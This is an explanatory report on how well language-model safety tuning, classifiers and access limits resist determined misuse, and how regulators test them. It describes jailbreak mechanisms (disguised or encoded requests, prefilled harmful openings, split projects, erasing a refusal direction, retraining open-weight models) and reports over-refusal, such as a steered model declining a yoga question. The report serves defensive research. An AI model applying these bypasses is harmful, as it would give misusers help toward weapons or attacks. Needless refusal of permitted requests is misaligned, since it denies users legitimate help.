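# Does safety tuning of language models hold up against determined misuse, and how well can regulators test it?

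## What safety tuning is, and who tries to get past it

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can now also write software and carry out long computer tasks unaided. Some of these abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a company's network, so developers use safety tuning, the part of training that aims to make a model's behaviour safe. Safety tuning includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers also add filters, monitoring and access limits around the model.

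Governments have begun to check whether these protections work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' consent because it has no legal power to compel access (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the US Department of Commerce. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) spells the acronym "CAISSI". The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models.

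### From predicting text to declining a request

A language model is first trained only to predict text. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the fragment that came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text. It has learned what the training text contained, including dangerous chemistry if nobody filtered that out, and it does not consistently refuse harmful requests.

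The habit comes from further training, which usually starts with example answers. People or other models write requests together with good replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate the replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard formula. If x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the fragments of the example reply, training lowers

loss = − average over all examples of Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

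where p is the probability the model gives to each fragment, given the request and the reply so far. The examples mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful requests that have a refusal as their reply. Nothing in the formula treats a refusal as special. It is one more piece of text that the model learns to find likely after a certain kind of request. Refusals need only make up about one example in twenty for the model to respond safely to most openly harmful prompts. Adding many more has a cost, which *RISA* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work: a model with too much of this training starts to refuse harmless requests as well.

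Next, human raters compare two or more answers to the same request, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT, was trained with both this method and example answers. A later method, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With both methods, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests by having raters prefer the refusals.

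Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Constitutional AI, a method from Claude's developer Anthropic, replaces their judgements of harm with a written list of principles. The model uses the list to criticise and rewrite its own answers, the developer trains it on the rewrites, and an AI system then does the rating. Some developers also train models on worked reasoning that justifies answering or declining. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) list example answers, preference pairs and this kind of reasoning as the current ways of teaching refusal.

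OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor companies building on the model can override, from defaults such as tone, which a user can change by asking. A hard rule forbids helping someone with a bomb, for example. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI aims for, and the company concedes that its models do not yet fully match it, partly because no training can cover every situation.

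### One request, worded twice

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to write him a doctor's note so that he can skip work, and mentions that he isn't ill. The model declines and offers to help him write an honest message to his manager. He then says he trains personnel staff and needs a realistic sample note for a course, and the model writes one.

The employee got the document he wanted by changing only his account of why he wanted it. A real trainer could have sent the second message word for word, and answering it would have been right. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives a similar pair of real prompts that ask for the same facts in different words. The company's o3 model, which had gone through refusal training, answered one in full and refused the other outright.

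Their remedy is to judge the safety of the answer rather than the request. In the first of two stages, the developer attaches the written safety policy to a prompt, has a reasoning model use the policy to write a reply, and discards replies that a judging model rates unsafe. The developer then trains the new model on the prompt without the policy, together with the reasoning and the reply, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The model also learns that, besides complying or refusing, it can give general guidance and leave out the operational detail.

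In the second stage two reward models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an invented example, a detailed answer that plainly breaks the policy might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and points to a legitimate alternative might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. Training therefore favors the most helpful response the policy allows. Asked for the sample sick note, a model trained this way might describe what such notes contain but leave out the letterhead and signature that would let one pass as genuine. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 in August 2025. The method still needs a policy that says where help becomes harmful, and OpenAI's test is whether the answer would materially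 lower the barrier to a harmful act.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and open weights

The employee's second message was a small example of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines this formally. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies some transformation T to it, and submits T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, comparing the model's reply M(T(P)) with the original request P, finds that the reply fulfils the original intent. The judge has to work from P because T(P) may look innocent. In the example, the judge would check whether the employee got a usable fake note and ignore the quality of the training material.

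A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole area, such as biology or cyberattack. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a paper with several UK AISI co-authors, use a stricter definition. They require a procedure that is automatic or trivial to carry out, and that gets the same response to any question as unrestricted access would. Under Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from June 2026, a method only has to bypass the safeguards "very broadly", in contrast to narrow jailbreaks that extract some information in specific circumstances. The looser definition is more useful for judging risk, because a technique can fall well short of unrestricted access and still help someone through most of a project. Breadth matters because a serious attack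 takes many steps, and a misuser with only narrow jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones as the work progresses.

A safeguard is any measure against misuse, whether developers train it into the model or place it around the model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the product. They include refusal training and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the product from using it, for instance by banning their accounts. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective as attackers learn. If someone gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, another safeguard may still block them. Developers and governments look for weaknesses in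 models and products by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission.

Most of this assumes that the model runs on the developer's computers. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and alter it. Zhang (2026) describes the consequences in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Someone with a copy can switch off outside filters and monitoring and retrain the model until it stops refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. The developer can neither see this nor recall the release. Xu and colleagues exclude retraining from their definition, so a good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence of how an open-weight model will fare once people modify it.

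### Refusal, resistance and uplift

"Is the model safe against misuse?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the model refuses a plain request. A tester can find out by sending it a list of openly harmful questions and counting the refusals. This takes little effort and is worth doing, since a model that fails this test won't stop anyone. But the employee with the sick note was using a model that passed it.

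Another question is whether the model and its surrounding safeguards still refuse an adaptive attacker, meaning one who changes approach when the system blocks something. Lists of fixed questions cannot settle this, because the attacker's next move depends on the last reply. A yes or no answer is not very informative either, because no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A stronger system takes longer to get past and then does less of the harmful work. Clymer and colleagues therefore have testers plot the hours spent evading safeguards against the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

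Another consideration is uplift, meaning how much more a misuser can do with the model than with the tools already available. The fake sick note scores close to zero, since anyone can find a template and fill it in with a word processor. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, gives a more serious example, a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, that jailbreak would have been severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same output rates zero.

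The baseline will keep moving. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once a freely available model can give the same help, a misuser gains little by getting past a closed one's safety tuning. This is only limited reassurance, because by then the help is available to everyone.

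Uplift also depends on how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues observe that if this takes more time than the answers would save, a rational misuser does better without the model. A safeguard that sometimes fails may therefore be adequate for one model but badly inadequate for a more capable successor, even if it fails at the same rate on both. Uplift depends on who is asking, too. An expert in virology needs little from a chatbot and can tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas a beginner may need help at every step and be unable to spot the mistakes.

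### The range of misusers

Zhang breaks the misuser down into six attributes, each with tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | In between | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Runs a private copy, builds tools around it, alters its parameters | Extends what the field thinks possible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Follows a protocol, plans an approach, solves problems alone | Mastery |
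| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | Groups of up to 100, with growing division of labour | Institution of 100 or more |
| Equipment and access | What the public can get | Entry to a laboratory or restricted system, or a purpose-built facility | Large facilities that run for years |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to six months | Over six months |

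An attacker can rank high on some attributes and low on others. A small extremist cell, for example, may have little money and no laboratory but know its subject well and have months to spare. Zhang built the tiers mostly from research on terrorism, biological weapons and computer crime, so the table describes plausible attackers but does not show how many of each kind exist.

The main evidence about people who have misused models comes from the abuse reports that developers publish. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that misusers mostly use models to speed up familiar work: gathering information, writing and debugging malicious software, and composing phishing messages. Groups that appear to work for states also use models for covert propaganda. Novel attacks are rare in the reports, though in July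 2026 researchers documented JadePuffer, the first known ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Abuse reports cover only the people a developer caught, and probably miss the most careful misusers.

Developers' safety policies are often vague about who might misuse a model. Zhang read the policies of twelve companies as of April 2026. Magic, a coding company, was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy specifies "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Others write only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Without a description, a claim that safeguards hold against "realistic" misuse is hard to check, because safeguards that stop an undergraduate working for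 a weekend might not stop a funded team working for three months.

Determined misuse is mainly a matter of persistence. The term covers anyone who meets a refusal, changes approach and keeps going for weeks. The lower end of the range is the novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as a person acting alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The upper end is a funded team of experts with months to work. The term excludes curious users who try a few wordings and give up. It also excludes intelligence services that could steal a model's parameters or train a model of their own, because safeguards on a public product would hardly slow them down.

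The least skilled attackers are more dangerous than their own skills suggest, because a novice who can't discover a universal jailbreak may still be able to copy one from a forum or buy one. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper plans for this by buying jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops to what a novice might conceivably pay.

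## Why trained refusals give way under pressure

Refusal training works by example, so a model refuses most reliably when a request resembles the training examples. Misusers therefore have a strong incentive to send requests that don't. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained in *Jailbroken* why such requests so often succeed, in terms that researchers still use. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest public models, and traced the failures to conflicts between training goals and to gaps in what safety tuning covers.

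### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. Most requests allow an answer that does all three. An attacker can word a request so that these goals conflict, and refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an improbable way. Training has penalised the model for both, so it may answer instead. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. The employee who wanted a fake sick note did something similar when he claimed to train personnel staff, which made helping look like the right response.

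Safety tuning leaves gaps in coverage, known as mismatched generalization, because it uses far fewer kinds of text than the earlier training in which a model learns to predict text. Through that earlier training, the model learns to handle encodings, rare languages and odd formats, but the harmful requests in its refusal training are mostly ordinary prose. If someone puts a harmful request into an unusual form, the model may understand it well enough to answer, yet fail to refuse it as it would the plain version.

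The researchers tried 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. Combinations of simple techniques worked best. One got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and another got Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers counted any answer that was on topic and did not grade its quality, so these figures measure how often refusal failed and give little indication of how much the answers would help someone cause harm.

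Some controls support the explanation. An attack that told the model to avoid the usual language of refusal worked on a quarter of the requests with GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the attack's instructions, it worked on none. But they could not inspect either model's training, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

Training against known attacks did not help much. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still succeeded on every request. Greater ability did not solve the problem either. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read one common text encoding, so harmful requests written in it failed. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered about a third of them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot block a message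 it cannot decode. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026) reports further support for the coverage explanation from tests that combined several attack techniques.

Attackers get around trained refusals in several main ways. They may disguise the purpose of a request, for instance as research or fiction, or translate or encode it so that it falls outside the range of the refusal examples. They may approach a forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation, so that no single message stands out. They may also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, which is especially hard for refusal training to handle because each part may deserve an answer on its own. In automated search, a program or a second language model generates and revises attempts until one works. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, most published attacks need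 no more access than an ordinary user has, and researchers have produced far fewer defences than attacks.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety tuning also changes less of a model's behaviour than its refusals suggest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with versions trained only to predict text. They fed both versions harmful answers and measured how much their predictions for each token (a word or part of a word) differed. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-tuned model continued it much as the untuned one would have.

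A little arithmetic shows how training can stop there. If x is the request and h₁, h₂ and so on are the fragments of a harmful answer, the probability of the whole answer is

p(h₁ … hₙ | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by stopping the model from starting one, without changing how likely it is to continue once it has started. The usual training methods do not correct this. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then change their minds, so the examples never show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalise.

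Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends heavily on the first words of its reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 69% of the same requests, but only 2% when researchers started its replies with an apology and a refusal, because it had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as one. When they instead started the safety-tuned model's replies with the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens. Many attacks that seem unrelated may therefore work for the same reason, which is that they keep the model from opening with a refusal.

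Later work suggests that a model can detect that its answer is harmful and still carry on writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity increasingly separates harmful from harmless material as an answer goes on. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through the answer, and the signal was much clearer at that marker than in the answer's own words.

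### A direction for refusal

Another line of research looks for refusal inside the model. At each step of processing a text, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal by taking a simple difference:

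r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Researchers computed a candidate direction at many points in each model's activations and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. In 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

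Two 2025 studies, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), complicated this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

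Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, vague questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of the refusals unrelated to safety in place, but erasing a direction computed from all 11 sets together suppressed refusals of every kind. The 2024 finding therefore holds in a weaker form, since one direction can still switch off most refusals even though it doesn't capture all of refusal's internal structure.

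Because recognising harm and refusing are separate, the right repair depends on which one a jailbreak disrupts. If the model still recognises the harm, developers need to strengthen the link from recognition to refusal. If it doesn't, they need more or better safety examples. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that counting refusals doesn't reveal which has happened. Both probably occur. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) cites studies in which successful jailbreaks suppressed the signals associated with refusal, and others in which they shifted the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones.

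### How close a refusal comes to an answer

Chatbots usually pick each fragment of text at random, with more probable fragments picked more often, so the same request can get different replies. If a model has a 2% chance of answering a harmful request each time it is asked, a tester who asks once will almost certainly record a refusal, but a misuser who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

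Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure this hidden chance directly. For a request x, they define harmful reachability as

H(x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all harmful continuations y of a fixed length

The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, so the researchers could not add up all of them. Instead, they followed at most the two most probable fragments at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 continuations. An AI grader marked each one as harmful or safe, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

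Researchers tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When each model always chose its most probable next fragment of text, all four had an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then measured harmful reachability for the plain requests and for versions reworded with 18 known jailbreak templates.

| Model | Harmful reachability, plain requests | Requests answered harmfully under at least one template | Highest harmful reachability under any template |
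|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

On plain requests, Mistral's harmful reachability was about a hundred times Llama's, although both models refused every request. Under the attack templates, the usual measure scored Mistral and the two Qwen models at 100%, while reachability still separated Mistral from the Qwen models. The Qwen models had looked almost as safe as Llama on plain requests, but they did worse than Mistral under attack. A low score on plain requests is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave under attack, even when the score measures probabilities instead of single replies.

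To check whether the measure predicts real behaviour, the researchers combined 30 of the requests with all 18 templates, sampled 100 full answers for each of the 540 combinations, and had a different AI grader judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Picking the template with the highest reachability for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as picking at random.

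The measure also helped automated red-teaming. On Llama-3.1-8B, searches guided by reachability and searches guided by a grader each succeeded in a little under 60% of runs. They succeeded on partly different requests, and together they covered 78%. But when the researchers also used reachability to choose which attempt to submit at the end, the success rate fell to 24%.

Eight fragments are only a few words, usually too few to contain anything dangerous, so the grader was probably judging whether the model had started to comply. That fits the finding about opening words, but a model that starts to comply and then stops would get an unfairly bad score. Ignoring the less probable branches can instead make a model look safer than it is. The tested models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and outsiders can't apply the method to a closed model unless its developer gives them the probabilities.

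### Training sturdier refusals

If safety tuning affects only the first few words of an answer, one remedy is to train the model to recover after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins, breaks off and turns into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary requests. When they then supplied the first 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57%. An automated search for text that triggers a harmful answer still succeeded on 18% of requests, half as often as before. The retraining slightly lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests, which graders preferred to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

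*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from training models in stages. Across three models, its method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization, and the suppression lasted well past the opening words.

OpenAI took a more ambitious approach with its o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training them to reason about the company's safety policies before answering, and OpenAI later built on this method for GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, o1 did better in OpenAI's own tests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at rejecting harmful requests while allowing appropriate ones.

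It is unclear whether the reasoning itself makes models safer. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. A simple statistical method could predict whether a model would eventually refuse, with 76% to 88% accuracy, based on the model's activations at the first fragment of its reasoning. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between refusing and complying, but most of those switches had no measurable effect on the reply. The researchers also compared each model with and without reasoning. Reasoning never improved the handling of harmful and harmless requests at once, and mostly made a model either more willing or less willing to answer both.

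They then tested nine published defences. A defence can always lower attack success by making a model refuse more of everything, so they also measured false positives, counting how often each model refused harmless requests. The results for RAPO, which trains a model to match the depth of its safety reasoning to the risk of the request, show how much depends on the model:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
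|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 34.7% | 6.0% → 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 55.4% | 38.5% → 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 44.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% |

The training made two models safer but more prone to refuse, and it made the other two both less safe and more prone to refuse. These figures exaggerate the everyday failure rate, because Ri and colleagues deliberately left out the easier harmful requests, which the models already handled almost perfectly. Much larger models may also make better use of their reasoning, but this experiment could not test that.

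*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examines models that learn safety reasoning from a stronger model's worked examples. These models learned the style of reasoning but still gave unsafe answers. When sampled eight times per request, though, they answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests they had failed on a single try. Their unsafe answers were also closer to the model's behaviour before this training. The researchers therefore generated eight answers to each request and kept the one produced with internal activity least like the original model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% across three sets of tests. It also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and each reply required eight times as much generation.

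Other groups report better results. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) trains on a model's internal activity as well as its text, and reports average safety gains of up to 90% in final answers while preserving reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) reports significant gains from rewarding a small reasoning model for safe reasoning.

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions with little connection to safety, such as whether one can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. They reasoned that a model trained to look past misleading wording would also detect disguised harm. On one jailbreak test, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave unsafe or borderline answers to 38% of requests after ordinary safety training, and to 25% when the trick questions came first. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 7.6%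 to 8.4%. On a harder test, however, the same model still failed 73% of the time. Adding trick questions to one of the best existing methods reduced average attack success from 17.4% to 15.1%.

These methods make misuse harder, sometimes considerably, but none brings the success rate of attacks close to zero against someone who keeps trying. Developers therefore also put classifiers and other safeguards around their models.

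### When the misuser has the parameters

Anyone running a private copy of an open-weight model can leave out those outer safeguards. Only the trained refusals then remain, and retraining removes them quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76% after four updates to its parameters, and to 88% after six. The retraining changed the first few words of the model's answers the most, so the shallowness of safety tuning may partly explain why so little retraining undoes it.

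Some people remove refusals without meaning to. After Qi and colleagues trained the same model on an ordinary dataset for summarising conversations, it answered 23% of harmful requests. A Gemma model given the same training hardly changed.

Arditi and colleagues showed that someone with a model's parameters can edit them so that it no longer produces the refusal direction, without retraining it or using any examples of harmful answers. The edited 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 78% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 8.5%. The edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model answered 4% with its default safety instructions in place and 63% without them, and anyone running a private copy can delete those instructions. The models kept most of their other abilities. Joad and colleagues could suppress every kind of refusal with one mixed direction, so even if refusal is more complicated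 than a single direction, that offers little protection against this kind of edit.

Developers who retrain models on customers' behalf have a better option, because they control the procedure. Qi and colleagues changed the training formula to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 then answered 4.6% of harmful requests instead of 89%. The model learned most harmless tasks about as well as before, but it scored 37% instead of 42% on school mathematics. This method doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone with a private copy can retrain it using the ordinary formula.

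Tamper-resistant training tries to find model parameters that keep their safeguards when someone retrains the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulated retraining attacks during training and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of retraining steps. But a determined misuser will not use only the attacks that the developer simulated. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a later paper led by Qi, found that modest changes to the attack could defeat defences of this kind, and warned that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are.

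Filtering the training data aims instead to leave the model with nothing dangerous to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text relevant to biological weapons. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added later, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, so a misuser who already has the right documents could get the model's help in understanding them.

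## The filters, monitoring and access limits added around a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check each request before, during and after the model's answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), released just before the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse as its main protections. Anthropic combines similar measures for its Claude Fable 5 model, an approach that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as "defense in depth", in which each safeguard has gaps but a misuser has to get past several safeguards.

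### The route of a request

One safeguard is to limit who can use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for cyberattack, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Only vetted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cyber safeguards. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI and Google also put their most cyber-capable versions behind separate access tiers.

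Access limits stop people who cannot get approval, but not an approved user who turns to misuse or a thief who takes over that user's account. Approval also doesn't determine what someone may do with the model. OpenAI warns developers that its Trusted Access programme doesn't set the scope of their security work, and advises them to check that they have permission for each sensitive action.

Next, an input classifier checks the request. It can block an openly harmful request before the model starts to answer, but it may miss one whose purpose is hidden. With Fable 5, the system passes a blocked request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. That model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding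 model whose flagged requests could go to the older GPT-5.2.

If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the newer model's improvement, because in the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI systems wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models.

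An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. It can catch harmful material even when the request looked innocent, but it may miss an answer in disguised language or one part of a harmful project that someone has split up.

Reviewing usage afterwards can catch some of these projects, because the evidence builds up over many conversations. Google (2026) uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its consumer products, and also follows social media and partner reports. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to cover more context. But the misuser may already have the answers by the time a reviewer finds a pattern.

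The developer can then ban or restrict the account. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. A ban interrupts a long project, but the misuser may come back under another name.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two detailed papers on its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To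 cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

The output classifier estimates, after each token, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens so far and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses, the system stops the answer at the first token k where

p(harmful | t₁ … tₖ) > τ

Users can therefore read a reply while the model is still writing it. The classifier also keeps checking after a harmful answer has begun, which addresses the weakness of refusals that depend on an answer's first few words.

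Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

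One reported attack briefly appeared to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, far too much for a public product.

The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers. In automated tests about chemical weapons, jailbreaks against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

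In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants which answers were good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

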